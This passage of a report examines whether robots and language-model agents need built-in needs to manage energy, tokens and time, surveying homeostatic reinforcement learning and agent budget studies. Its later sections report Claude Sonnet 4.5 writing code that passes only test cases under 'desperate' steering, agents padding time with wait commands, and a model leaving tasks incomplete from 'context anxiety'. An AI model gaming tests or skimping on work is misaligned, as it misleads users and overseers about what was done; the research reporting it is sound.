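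Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that collects as much of this reward as possible also keeps its internal state as close as possible to the set point over time. Let D₀ be the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on the drives after each step. With a discount factor γ, the total reward is

$$(D_0 - D_1) + \gamma(D_1 - D_2) + \dots = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\big(D_1 + \gamma D_2 + \dots\big)$$

On the left, each later drive is subtracted when the agent enters a state and added back, slightly discounted, when it leaves. The starting drive is fixed, so the agent can increase its total reward only by reducing the discounted sum of drives in the last bracket.

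The table compares three ways of getting from level 60 to level 100 in two steps, with squared distance.

| Levels | Drive after each step | Total reward if γ = 0.9 | Total reward if γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 100, 100 | 0, 0 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 60, 80, 100 | 400, 0 | 1,560 | 1,600 |
| 60, 20, 100 | 6,400, 0 | 960 | 1,600 |

The direct route is best if the agent discounts future rewards. Otherwise, the agent has no reason to avoid nearly starving on the way, because it will get back every point it loses. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is one reason for animals to discount the future.

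The proof also assumes that the agent's estimates of how food will affect it are right on average, and that the routes being compared end at the set point. However, *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) derives the same relation in continuous time for an agent with no final step.

The proof shows that, under these conditions, two ways of describing one goal agree. It doesn't compare that goal with any other, so it doesn't establish whether a delivery robot would deliver more parcels if it also had a set point.

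A little algebra shows what would happen to such a robot. Each reward can be split as follows:

$$D_t - D_{t+1} = (D_t - \gamma D_{t+1}) - (1-\gamma)D_{t+1}$$

The first part is the discounted form of the bonus that Ng, Harada and Russell described, so it doesn't change which behaviour is best. Only the second part, a penalty for being away from the set point, does that. When γ is 0.99, the penalty at each step is a hundredth of the drive. So if a designer added a reward for drive reduction to a robot's reward for deliveries, most of the added reward would serve to guide learning, and only a small remainder would give the robot a lasting concern for charge for its own sake.

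### Anticipation, caution and a failed drink

Hull's critics complained that animals often act before they have a deficit to reduce. In a 1980 experiment, rats received alcohol every day after the same cue. Alcohol lowers body temperature, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because their bodies had learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learns to do the same. Warming up early moves it slightly away from its set point, but this is less punishing than the fall that would otherwise follow. A robot with a battery set point of 80 per cent could learn in the same way to charge to 95 per cent before a long trip.

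The agents also learned to avoid extremes without experiencing them. In one simulation, an agent started 30 units from its set point, knew nothing about the value of its actions, and moved one unit at a time. In a million moves it never got more than 40 units from the set point. When Keramati and Gutkin followed 100,000 such agents for 1,500 moves each, the furthest any of them strayed was 61 units. A long run of steps in the wrong direction is unlikely, and each time an agent returns to a level it has already visited, it is less inclined to head outwards again. This result depends in large part on the steps being small. A robot that can use half its battery on one steep hill may run out of power before it learns to avoid such hills.

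An older experiment with thirsty birds is evidence against a simple link between needs and motives. After the birds had learned to peck a key for water, the experimenter disconnected it and gave them a new one. Pecking the new key delivered water to the mouth for one group and the same amount through a tube into the stomach for the other. Only the birds that drank by mouth switched to the new key. Keramati and Gutkin explain this by making reward depend on the animal's estimate of what the water will do, which it bases on taste and feel. The birds with the tube got the water they needed but tasted nothing, so their estimate and their reward stayed at zero.

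Saccharin causes the opposite mistake, because it tastes as if it contained energy. Keramati and Gutkin model very tasty food by adding a fixed bonus T to the reward for each portion of size K. When need is measured as the squared distance from the set point, this bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K). For example, if a robot with a set point of 100 received an extra 100 points each time it gained ten units of charge, it would behave as if its set point were 105. A need-based reward therefore keeps a system near its set point only as long as the reward reflects what the system needs.

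### What the approach adds and where it struggles

Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, review a decade of work on the theory. In their view, ordinary reinforcement learning explains how an animal learns to get rewards but leaves the modeller to decide what is rewarding. Classical theories of homeostasis define the state the animal should return to but don't explain how it learns where to find food. The combined theory covers both what is rewarding and how the animal learns to get it.

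Minimising deviations from set points can also explain behaviour that seems counterproductive. A fever moves body temperature further from its set point, but it helps clear an infection that has pushed other variables away from theirs. An agent that adds up all its deviations over a long period will accept a fever to shorten an infection. Need can also produce movement without a separate reward for it, since a hungry agent has to walk to reach food.

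Exploration is harder for an agent driven by its needs than for an ordinary learner. Once it has found water, it has to stay close enough to drink while also searching for food, and how long it can safely search depends on how thirsty it is. Yoshida and colleagues think existing methods for balancing exploration against the use of known resources would need changes, because the value of a reward shifts with the agent's internal state. They suggest using curiosity-type rewards to help the agent explore. They also cite work by Zack Dulberg and others in which each need had its own learner, and the learners competed to choose the next action. This seemed to help in complex environments, but all the agents compared were driven by needs.

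The theory also cannot explain behavior when there is no variable to regulate. Keramati and Gutkin list novelty and social rewards as open problems, and they point out that parents sometimes sacrifice themselves for their young, which the need to regulate their own blood sugar would not explain.

Yoshida and colleagues present the agent's independence from a reward system outside its own body as an advantage for engineers. The robot does calculate its reward internally, but someone still has to choose which variables count, how steeply the drive rises, and where the set points are. In the first example, moving the set point from 100 to 60 changes the value of ten units of food to an animal at level 60 from 700 points to −100. Evolution made these choices for animals, but an engineer makes them for a robot. The robot's set points are therefore assigned goals like any other, and the engineer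 may choose them for reasons that have nothing to do with the robot, such as making the battery last until the warranty runs out.

### Robots that had to find their own charge

In 1948 and 1949, William Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, built two self-charging robots, Elmer and Elsie, which became known as tortoises because of their shells. Each had two electronic valves, a light sensor and a switch that closed when the shell bumped into something. A tortoise moved towards moderate light and turned away from bright light. Its hutch contained a charger and a bright lamp. When its battery was full, the tortoise approached the hutch but turned away as the light became too bright. As the battery ran down, the amplifier behind the light sensor lost sensitivity, so the lamp no longer drove the tortoise away and it entered the hutch and connected to the charger.

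The tortoise's falling voltage changed how its circuit responded to light. In a suitable room this was enough to keep the machine running, although no part of it measured its charge, assigned a value to it or received a reward for it. An agent can therefore manage a resource without knowing about it. But the tortoises had no other task, and Walter's demonstrations couldn't show how they would have compared with a robot that had one.

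David McFarland, the Oxford zoologist behind the experiment with the thirsty birds, later studied robots that have to work as well as keep themselves fuelled. In a 1997 paper, he and Emmet Spier described a self-sufficient robot as repeating a cycle of working, finding fuel and refuelling. The robot gets stranded if it works for too long, but is no use to its owner if it refuels too often. They were interested in simple rules for managing such conflicts, including one that multiplies the robot's shortage of a resource by how easily it can get that resource at the moment.

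The rule applies to work as well as fuel. Suppose a robot is 30 units short of charge and 50 units behind with its work. It is passing a charger, which scores 0.9 for ease, while the work is farther away and scores 0.4. Multiplying each deficit by its ease gives 27 for recharging and 20 for working, so the robot recharges. If the charger were far away and scored only 0.2, recharging would score 6 and the robot would carry on to its work. This makes the robot opportunistic, since it recharges when it happens to be near a charger instead of waiting until it is nearly empty. The robot has to measure both deficits to use the rule, but the rule works equally well whether charge matters for its own sake or only for the sake of the work.

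In Brussels in the 1990s, McFarland and the computer scientist Luc Steels went further and made the robots' energy supply depend on their work. Their robots shared an arena with a charging station and several boxes containing lamps. The lamps drew on the same supply of energy as the station, so a robot that pushed against the boxes and dimmed the lamps left more for itself. Unlike the delivery robot, which looks after its battery so that it can work, these robots worked to get energy, much as the travel agent books trips to earn a living. The arrangement lasts only as long as the designer controls the energy supply, because a robot that could charge elsewhere would have no further reason to work.

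In the Cyber Rodent project, which Kenji Doya and Eiji Uchibe led in Japan from the early 2000s, small wheeled robots had to find and capture battery packs on the floor, and could "mate" by exchanging parts of their control programs over an infrared link. In a 2008 paper, Uchibe and Doya gave the robots "extrinsic" rewards for recharging, mating and avoiding collisions, then used a process modelled on evolution to find additional "intrinsic" rewards. This process produced rewards for *seeing* battery packs and other robots, which encouraged the robots to approach them.

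The Cyber Rodent experiment used the need for energy as its fixed standard, and evolution added intermediate rewards that helped the robots meet it, much like the penalty for thirst that Singh and colleagues found. This is good evidence that intermediate rewards help robots learn. But charge was already part of the goal, so we can't use the experiment to draw conclusions about a robot that reads its battery gauge but is rewarded only for someone else's task.

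### Agents trained only to keep their bodies in balance

Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi (2023) acknowledge in *Reinforcement learning and neural architecture for behavioural homeostasis* that homeostatic reinforcement learning was limited for years to very small environments. Naoto Yoshida, now at Kyoto University, has done much to extend it to larger ones. The agents in Yoshida (2018) learned from a single reward based on survival to eat food, avoid poison and keep their essential variables stable, in some cases using visual input.

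*Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021) extended this to controlling a simulated body's movements. In one test world from this line of work, a four-legged creature has to collect two kinds of food, each of which restores a different internal variable. The creature starts out unable to walk, and its only reward is the change in its drive, but it learns to coordinate its legs, steer towards food and choose whichever kind it is short of. The study also compared several homeostatic rewards from earlier research, and the change in drive worked best.

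In a 2024 preprint, Yoshida, Hoshinori Kanazawa and Yasuo Kuniyoshi applied the method to a robot. The robot learned to walk, go to food, rest when its motors got hot and shiver when they were cold, although the reward included none of these behaviours. *Crafter*, a simplified Minecraft that researchers use as a test, requires a player to maintain its food, water and energy levels, and normally rewards it for unlocking 22 achievements. *Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning* reports that an agent rewarded only for the state of its body learned to forage, collect water, fight and build shelters.

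These results are strong evidence that a few bodily variables can produce varied behaviour. They support the idea in the ICLR paper on artificial hunger that a need can lead an agent to teach itself skills, at least in worlds where those skills help meet the need. If the food were within reach from the start, the four-legged creature would have little reason to learn to walk.

They do much less to show that the need is *required*. The 2021 study compared different homeostatic rewards with each other. A more direct test would give another agent the same body and the same readings but reward it with one point for each moment it stayed alive. That agent would value its internal variables only as a means to survival. An even more direct test would use an agent with a job, such as carrying objects between two places, that had to eat to keep doing it. If these agents learned just as well, the set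 points would have added nothing that the readings and some other goal couldn't supply. If they learned more slowly but ended up equally good, the set points would have been useful for speeding up learning.

One experiment in this field, reported in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024), separates information about a need from the motive to meet it, though the need is another agent's. Observing a partner's condition wasn't enough to make an agent help. This doesn't show that information about a resource is generally useless without concern for it, because the partner's hunger didn't affect anything the observing agent was pursuing, whereas a low battery greatly affects whether a robot can deliver its parcels.

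Some supporters of this approach describe it in terms that largely contradict the original claim about intrinsic motivation. *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents* argues for homeostasis as an open-ended objective but calls it "a general, integrative extrinsic motivation", which agrees with Baldassarre's classification of hunger as extrinsic.

### Networks that suffer from their own mistakes

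The machines so far had a real or simulated body that could run out of something. In *Need is All You Need* (2022), Kingson Man, the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and Hartmut Neven instead made a neural network's ability to learn depend on what it did. Their networks sorted images of handwritten digits or items of clothing. How a network classified an image had excitatory or inhibitory effects on its artificial neurons, which altered its learning rate, or how much it changes in response to each new example. Mistakes could therefore interfere with the network's own functioning, and recognising images correctly helped it to regulate itself.

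Man, Damasio and Neven tested the networks on "concept shift", in which the correct labels change over time. For example, images a network has learned to call sevens might later count as twos. The vulnerable networks adapted better than ordinary ones, and their advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest. They also did well when the speed of change varied.

But the design both makes the network vulnerable and ties its learning rate to its performance. A network in a changing world benefits from learning faster after a run of errors, because the errors suggest that its old knowledge is out of date. A programmer can write that rule directly, by measuring recent errors and raising the learning rate when they increase. Such a network would have the same information and flexibility without being vulnerable. If the vulnerable network outperforms an ordinary one whose learning rate is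 steadier, that is evidence that flexibility helps. Testing whether vulnerability contributes anything more would require comparing it with the programmer's version.

### A battery and a clock in the reward

The clearest test of a motivational signal based on both energy and time is the navigation study that compares a low battery to hunger. In *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026) simulated four agents that searched a 24-by-36-cell grid for a radio beacon. The search ended when they located the beacon to within half a metre, which earned each agent 100 points. Agents lost points for collisions and for entering areas without GPS, and gained some for passing through doorways likely to improve reception.

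If b is the fraction of the battery that remains and τ the fraction of the mission time that has passed, the signal is

$$M = 0.4(1-b) + 0.4\tau$$

At each step, the agent loses 0.6 × M points. With half the battery left and half the time gone, M is 0.4 and the agent loses 0.24 points. It can lose at most 0.48 points in one step. A higher M also makes the agent's choices less random, so it explores less as its resources run down.

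Shan and colleagues trained four versions of their agents with and without the signal for up to 1,200 attempts, and averaged the results over 40 simulations. The signal made every version learn faster but had much less effect on final performance. In the example they show in detail, the agents with the signal were heading for the beacon by the hundredth attempt, while the others were still wandering. By the last attempt, both groups took direct routes without collisions.

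This study is better than most because the same agents ran with and without the motive. But the agents without it are the wrong comparison for this report's question. All the agents recorded their battery and time, but they chose their actions from a table of values that listed only their position. An agent in a doorway would look up the same values at 90 per cent charge as at 10 per cent. So the agents without the motive had no way to take the battery into account, and those with it could do so only by losing points and acting less randomly. A fair comparison would use agents without the motive that had battery and time in their table and a reward for finding the beacon.

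The agents may also have learned faster simply because the energy signal acted much like a fixed penalty for each step, which programmers have long used to teach agents to take short routes. The grid had no charger, so an agent low on energy had no way to restore it. It lost nearly the same number of points whichever way it moved, and the losses added up with every step. If a fixed penalty of 0.24 points a step had worked as well, "hunger" would just be another name for that penalty.

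Shan and colleagues compare the agents without the signal to rats in classic experiments. The rats explored a maze when they weren't hungry and later ran straight to the goal once they had a reason to. Those experiments fit the other side of the argument at least as well, because the rats had evidently learned the layout without being hungry, and hunger gave them a reason to use it.

### The robot vacuum

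The robot vacuum cleaner is a challenge to the claim that a machine must care about its energy in order to manage it. A typical one cleans until its battery falls to a certain level, finds its dock by following an infrared signal or a stored map, recharges, and often goes back to finish the room. It does this with a battery reading and a rule, and doesn't need a reward, a set point or any estimate of what a minute of cleaning is worth.

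For decades, engineers have built robots that act on their energy needs. According to *Utility Theory based Cognitive Modeling in the Application of Robotics* (Yang, 2023), behaviour-based robots, which run many simple behaviours side by side, give top priority to basics such as avoiding obstacles and charging the battery. In most designs, engineers fix the order of priority that settles conflicts between behaviours, including where charging ranks.

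This counterexample applies only to managing a resource, not to agency in one's own right. One might also object that the vacuum works only because its designers anticipated the conditions it would face, and that a general-purpose agent wouldn't have this help.

The reply is right about the vacuum. Suppose it turns back when its battery falls to 15 per cent, and a new battery lasts 60 minutes. That leaves 9 minutes for the return trip, which takes 6 minutes from the furthest room. After a few years, a full charge lasts only 30 minutes, so 15 per cent leaves 4.5 minutes, and the vacuum stops 1.5 minutes short of its dock. It will do the same the next day, because the threshold is fixed. It will also turn back at 15 per cent when only one square metre is left to clean, or when its owner has moved the dock into the room where it is working.

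A better rule would deal with some of this. The vacuum could keep track of how long its battery really lasts and how far it is from the dock, and turn back when it has only two minutes more battery time than the trip takes. That requires more information and some arithmetic, but still no concern for charge. The new rule would also fail if someone closed the door to the room with the dock, or laid a thick carpet that doubled the energy the vacuum uses in the hall but not elsewhere.

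A robot vacuum that had to cope with unforeseen changes would need to learn, which requires some signal of how well it is doing. That signal could be a reward for clean floors. If the vacuum ran out of charge in the hall, it would miss the next day's cleaning, and after enough such days it would learn to return to its charger earlier. A reward for keeping its battery near a set level would give it useful feedback sooner, because it would start to lose reward as soon as the battery began to drain. The best practical case for need-based motivation is that this earlier feedback helps machines that must learn from only a few failures.

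The set point can also keep the vacuum on its dock. Suppose points are based on squared distance from the set point, a cleaning trip takes the charge from 100 to 60 in one step, and a recharge restores it in the next. The vacuum loses 1,600 points on the trip and regains them a step later. If γ is 0.99, the regained points are worth 1,584, for a net loss of 16. Cleaning a room then has to be worth more than 16 points, or the vacuum will do best by staying on its dock. If γ is 0.9, cleaning has to be worth more than 160. A designer would have to work out these figures before switching the vacuum on and check them again when the battery had aged.

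## Do language-model agents manage time, tokens and money without needs of their own?

The Lisbon assistant is a language model that reads, reasons and uses software in a loop. It has no battery to keep charged, and the company that runs it pays for the electricity. Its developer gave it no set point or drive. It still works under several limits, and researchers have begun to measure how well similar agents cope with them.

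### What runs out, and how the agent finds out

Language models read and write text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, including its instructions, the pages it has opened and its own reasoning. A window of 200,000 tokens holds roughly 150,000 words, so an assistant that reads enough hotel reviews will have to summarise or drop some of them. Tokens also cost money, as do many tool calls (requests to outside software such as a search engine), and the user has to wait while the assistant works. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates an agent's internal budget, which its own computation uses up, from its external budget, which its actions commit. Comparing flights uses tokens from the internal budget, while buying a ticket uses money from the external one.

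Some agents see a running total because the program around the model writes it into the input. Others have no total but tend to be brief because their training rewarded short answers. Many have neither the total nor the training. *Does Claude get desperate when it's running out of tokens?* informally tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a hidden limit that ended each answer after 250 tokens. The model wrote answers of normal length, and the limit cut off 82 per cent of them. When the prompt included a notice that about 500 tokens remained, every answer was correct. The comparison favours the informed model, because its limit was twice as large and wasn't enforced. Each task was also run only ten times in each of these conditions. Even so, a small sample is enough to make it believable that a model can't plan around a limit it has no information about.

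### Showing the budget, and charging for it

In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave web-search agents a running count of their tool calls. After every search or page visit, the agent's input included how many calls of each kind it had used and how many were left. They tested three models on three sets of difficult research questions, and accuracy rose in all nine comparisons, by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points.

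The table gives their results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web.

| Counter | Calls allowed per tool | Correct answers | Searches made | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2 cents |
| No | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 8.0 cents |
| No | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9 cents |
| Yes | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8 cents |

Without the counter, the agent made about 14 searches whether it was allowed 30 or 100. It tended to stop with most of its allowance unused because it thought it had an answer or was stuck. With the counter and only ten calls, it did as well as it had with a hundred calls and no counter, and cost about a third less. But when both versions were limited to ten calls, the agent with the counter searched more and cost more than the one without. Part of the benefit therefore came from knowing that it had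 calls left, and a dislike of using them would have worked against that benefit.

However, the counter comes with guidelines on how to search at different budget levels and an instruction to make the best use of what is left, so some of the gain may come from this advice rather than from the count itself.

A stated budget also changes how long a model reasons before a single answer, though not always as intended. Han and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning*, give an example in which a model used 258 tokens on a problem with no stated budget, 86 with a budget of 50, and 157 with a budget of 10. Training can make models follow such numbers much more closely. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, rewarded a model for a correct answer and subtracted a penalty for missing the requested length:

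$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - \alpha\,|n_{\text{requested}} - n_{\text{used}}|$$

If α is 0.0003 points per token, an answer loses 0.3 points for being 1,000 tokens too long or too short. This reward teaches a model to hit a target length rather than to use fewer tokens.

An agent that works over many turns has a harder problem, because it has to divide one budget among them. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, trained two small Qwen3.5 models on AppWorld, where an agent completes everyday requests by writing code over several turns. The input at every turn included the total and remaining budget, in tokens, tool calls or steps. Even with this information, both models struggled to succeed within the budget before training. Models trained on task success alone did much worse than models that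 were also penalised for exceeding the budget. The penalised models succeeded within the budget more often, kept to it more often without being stopped, and adjusted to budgets they hadn't met in training.

The agents trained on success alone had no reason to economise, since they received the full reward however far they overspent. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that information isn't enough and that an agent has to care about what it spends. The delivery robot, by contrast, can't make any more deliveries once its charge runs out. Lamb and colleagues included a closer match to the robot, in which the attempt ended when the budget ran out and only task success earned a reward. That gives an agent an instrumental reason to budget. The drawback is that cutting off an attempt that would have succeeded slightly late loses an example of how to do the task.

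Different penalties also encourage different behaviour. One reward gives 1 for success within the budget and 0 otherwise. Another gives −1 whenever the agent overspends, even if it completes the task. Suppose an agent is almost out of budget and has one last attempt, which will either succeed within the budget, with probability p, or run over. With the first reward the attempt is worth p, so the agent should always make it. With the second it is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so the agent should give up unless its chances are better than even. That helps explain why the second reward generally produced the best compliance, while another, whose penalty grows smoothly with overspending, most often produced the most successes.

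Two of the rewards that Lamb and colleagues tried penalize all spending, even when it is well within the budget, and so come closest to rewarding thrift for its own sake. But the three rewards that did best on at least one measure do not penalize spending within the budget. Models trained with those three learned to respect a limit that the user had set, which is part of the assigned goal, and had no incentive to finish with tokens left over. The models were small and the tasks came from a few simulated environments, so larger agents might respond differently.

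### Predicting what a task will take

To decide whether to continue, an agent needs to know what it has left, how much the rest of the task will use, and whether it is likely to succeed. Lin and colleagues tested whether models can estimate the last two, separately from whether they can do the work. They let five models attempt tasks with no limit and recorded each run. They then replayed each run to the model that had produced it, stopping at each turn to ask it either to give a range for how much more the task would use or to declare that success was impossible.

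In all four settings, all five models underestimated the resources they still needed more often than they overestimated them. On runs that eventually failed, they mostly still rated success as possible after using 60 per cent of the budget, and predicted failure only in the last fifth. A model that was good at a task wasn't necessarily good at predicting how much it would use. On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 72 per cent, but its predicted ranges contained the true amount only 30 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for GPT-5.2 Instant, which solved 58 per cent.

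An agent that keeps using tokens on a hopeless task may therefore care about tokens but wrongly think it is about to succeed. A stronger desire to save tokens would make it stop sooner, but would also make it abandon promising attempts.

An agent can save tokens by making better use of its own estimates of success. When Lin and colleagues stopped runs as soon as the model rated success as impossible, they saved between 28 and 64 per cent of the tokens used on failed runs, but the success rate fell by between 1.6 and 4.2 percentage points. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and fails at 40, using 2,500 tokens on each failure. At the midpoints of both ranges, early stopping saves 46,000 tokens and loses about three successes, so it is worthwhile if a success is worth less than about 16,000 tokens to the user. This applies the stopping rule again, which requires a value for tokens and an unbiased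 forecast of success.

Forecasting time is harder, because a language model has no internal clock. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) suggests that a model could estimate elapsed time from the number of tokens it has processed, but a user who pastes in a long document adds thousands of tokens in a second. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026), Garikaparthi asked models how long they would take on 68 short tasks. GPT-5's typical estimate was about six times too long. Given pairs in which the task labelled harder was actually quicker, GPT-5 correctly picked the longer task in only 2 of 11 cases, so it seems to have judged time by apparent difficulty. In longer tasks with tools, GPT-4o reported 30 seconds for work that had taken ten minutes.

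Newer agents can tell how long they have worked mainly by reading timestamps and other clues. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested three of these agents on 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks. When they asked GPT-5.6 Sol how long a finished run had taken, its answers were typically off by a factor of 1.07. When they removed the timestamps and other clues from the record of the run, its typical error rose to a factor of 5.4. The errors of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 rose to a factor of about 2.6.

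Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked the agents to work on each task for a full stated time, from about a minute to 60 hours.

| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical miss | Change in working time when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.9 times | 1.9 times as long |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.8 times | 5.0 times as long |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.2 times | 12.1 times as long |

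Astra followed the requested time best, but that isn't the same as managing effort well. For nearly two thirds of the tasks, the score was the same with the shortest and the longest request. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs with readable records, the agent appeared to finish, then ran a command that waited for the time to pass. Fable mostly took as long as the task needed. It responded much more to the requested time on open-ended work, such as improving a program's performance, where there is always more to do. On many tasks, Fable was sensible to stop early, even though it disobeyed the user. But stopping early sometimes lost it points. On one computer-use task, it scored 36 per cent when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100 per cent when asked to work for an hour.

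None of this suggests that the agents value their time for its own sake. Astra, for example, waited when it could have handed in its work, though an agent that wanted to save its own time would have had some reason to hand it in.

### "Context anxiety"

In September 2025, the software company Cognition had to rebuild Devin, its coding agent, to work with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that this was the first model Cognition had seen that was aware of its own context window. When the model estimated that the window was nearly full, it took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete, even with plenty of room left. It consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, but gave very precise figures. Cognition called the behaviour "context anxiety".

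Telling the model not to hurry helped only when the engineers put reminders at both the beginning and the end of the prompt. They also enabled a million-token context window but capped use at 200,000 tokens. This worked well, and the model then behaved as if it had ample room.

The remedy changed the model's estimate of the limit, leaving it much higher than the space the model could actually use, and the model's behaviour followed the estimate. A delivery robot would likewise turn back early if a faulty gauge read 5 per cent when the battery was half full. Its owner would repair the gauge before concluding that the robot had the wrong motives.

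Stopping with tokens to spare does not pass the behavioural test for a final concern, even though the leftover tokens were no use to the task. The test requires an agent to know that saving has no further use, and this model estimated that it was about to run out. If it had valued unused tokens for their own sake, it should also have been sparing with them at the start, but Cognition observed that it ran many tool calls in parallel early on and became more cautious near the limit. An agent should behave this way if it would rather hand in something incomplete than lose everything when the window fills up. A model might also learn this behaviour from training in which running out of room meant failure, whether or not it does any such reasoning at the time.

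The model's efforts to save context space could use up that space. Cognition found that the model sometimes spent more tokens on notes and summaries than on solving the problem, and that it wrote longer summaries when the context window was shorter. An agent with a good estimate of a summary's value would have written less.

### The "desperate" representation

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which makes Claude, studied the internal activity of the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had it write stories in which a character felt one of 171 emotions, from "happy" to "desperate". They recorded the model's activity as it processed the stories and averaged it for each emotion. They then subtracted the average across all emotions, which left a pattern, or vector, characteristic of each one. This let them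 measure how strongly a vector was active when the model processed other text, or add the vector to the model's activity, which researchers call steering.

In one coding session, the "desperate" vector became active and the "happy" vector became less active when the model noted how much of its token budget it had used. The model wrote, "We're at 501k tokens, so I need to be efficient."

The evidence that this vector affects behaviour comes from other situations. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model cheated, for instance by writing code that worked only on the test cases, about 5 per cent of the time when they steered it strongly against "desperate" and about 70 per cent of the time when they steered it strongly towards "desperate". Steering towards "calm" reduced cheating from about 65 per cent to about 10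 per cent. In one of these tasks, the model steered towards "desperate" cheated every time, with no sign of distress in its text.

Nobody has tested the whole sequence in which a model runs low on tokens, becomes desperate and cuts corners, though these findings may fit together that way. The token example is a single passage from a single session, and the steering experiments used impossible tests instead of shrinking budgets. The informal test of 250 calls was meant to check the connection, but it measured only the model's answers and not its internal activity. Its results also don't fit the sequence especially well, since telling the model that its budget was small shortened its planning without making its answers worse.

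Even the complete story would not show that the model cares about tokens for their own sake. A person who badly wants to finish a job can be desperate about a deadline without caring about time as such. The "desperate" vector is also active when a user has lost his savings and received an eviction notice, so it represents a concept that can apply to anyone in the conversation. Sofroniew and colleagues found that such vectors mostly reflect what matters for the text the model is about to write, and they found no lasting emotional state belonging to Claude. When the model's cheating solution passed the tests, the vector became less active, even though the model had used still more tokens by then. In that session at least, the vector's activity tracked trouble with the task more closely than it tracked resource use.

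Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds that these findings don't show whether language models feel anything. It suggests that teaching models not to associate failed tests with desperation could reduce bad code. If so, a designer would want to weaken this particular response to pressure. The emotion-like pattern made the work worse in this case, although emotions may help people ration their effort.

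### A language model with an energy supply

*Metabolic Self-Organization*, a May 2026 preprint, gave a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a finite energy budget. The model used up energy as it wrote, in amounts set by a mathematical measure based on its own activity. In some conditions, the system wrote the state of the energy supply into the model's input. The model lasted more than 31 steps with this feedback and about 20 without it. Removing the feedback led to collapse within 13 steps.

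The preprint concludes that "existential vulnerability" can bring about agency, but it compares a model that receives readings of its energy with one that doesn't. The energy ran down in both cases, so both models were equally vulnerable. The difference in survival therefore supports the view that information helps an agent make a resource last, which is the least disputed claim in the debate.

Someone who thinks vulnerability matters could say that the readings affected the model only because it could really run out of energy. Testing this would require varying the gauge reading and the real energy supply separately. One group would see a falling gauge that had no effect on anything, and another would see false readings while the real energy ran down. A third should see unrelated numbers, because any addition to a language model's input can change what it writes. If the model economised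 just as much when the gauge did not reflect its real energy, its behaviour would not depend on actual vulnerability. Cognition's million-token window was an accidental experiment of this kind, and the model responded to the apparent limit.

The same preprint reports that the model lasted 20.5 steps when disturbances drifted gradually and 8.6 when they jumped about at random, which suggests that survival depended heavily on predictable conditions. With feedback, the quantity that determined energy use hardly varied with the energy level, which the preprint calls "constant frugality". Using a fixed store evenly is reasonable if every step is equally valuable, but survival time doesn't measure whether the steps were valuable. The surest way for such a model to last longer is to use as little energy as possible, so a version that wrote almost nothing might outlast one that did useful work. A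 better test would give the model a job and compare a version that had only the gauge with one that also gained from staying alive.

### What models report about their motivation

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, asked five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do tasks from a set of more than 1,300. Coding tasks tended to get high ratings, and repetitive ones, like counting to a billion, got low ratings. The ratings hardly changed when the researchers asked again.

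The ratings were also somewhat related to behaviour. When a model had to pick one of two tasks, it was more likely to pick the one it had rated higher in a separate session. Higher ratings also went with better performance (correlations of 0.33 to 0.41) and more apparent effort (0.31 to 0.44), both as judged by another language model. Ratings were less strongly related to answer length.

These correlations may partly reflect differences between kinds of task. Task category accounted for 68 per cent of the variation in the ratings, and a model is likely to do better at explaining a piece of code than at counting to a billion, whatever its motivation. Nahum and colleagues therefore also added the same short message to many different tasks. A message that called the task futile reduced both effort and performance, but it included the words "no point in trying hard", so a model that tried less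 may just have been following instructions. Encouragement and promises of money reliably raised the ratings but had mixed effects on the work. None of the models had any money, yet for four of the five, a threat to take money away worked better than a promise of the same amount.

People show a similar aversion to losses, so the models probably learned theirs from human writing. The models' ratings agreed fairly well with what human participants expected to motivate a person. For example, participants thought that people would be keen to volunteer at an animal shelter but AI systems wouldn't, and the models said they were keen. A system trained on human writing could easily learn to talk and choose like this without any needs of its own. Nahum and colleagues claim only that the models behave as if they were motivated, which their results support reasonably well. The results don't show that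 effort depends on a scarcity the model faces, since one sentence at the top of a prompt was enough to change how much effort the models made.

### Agents that have to earn or forage

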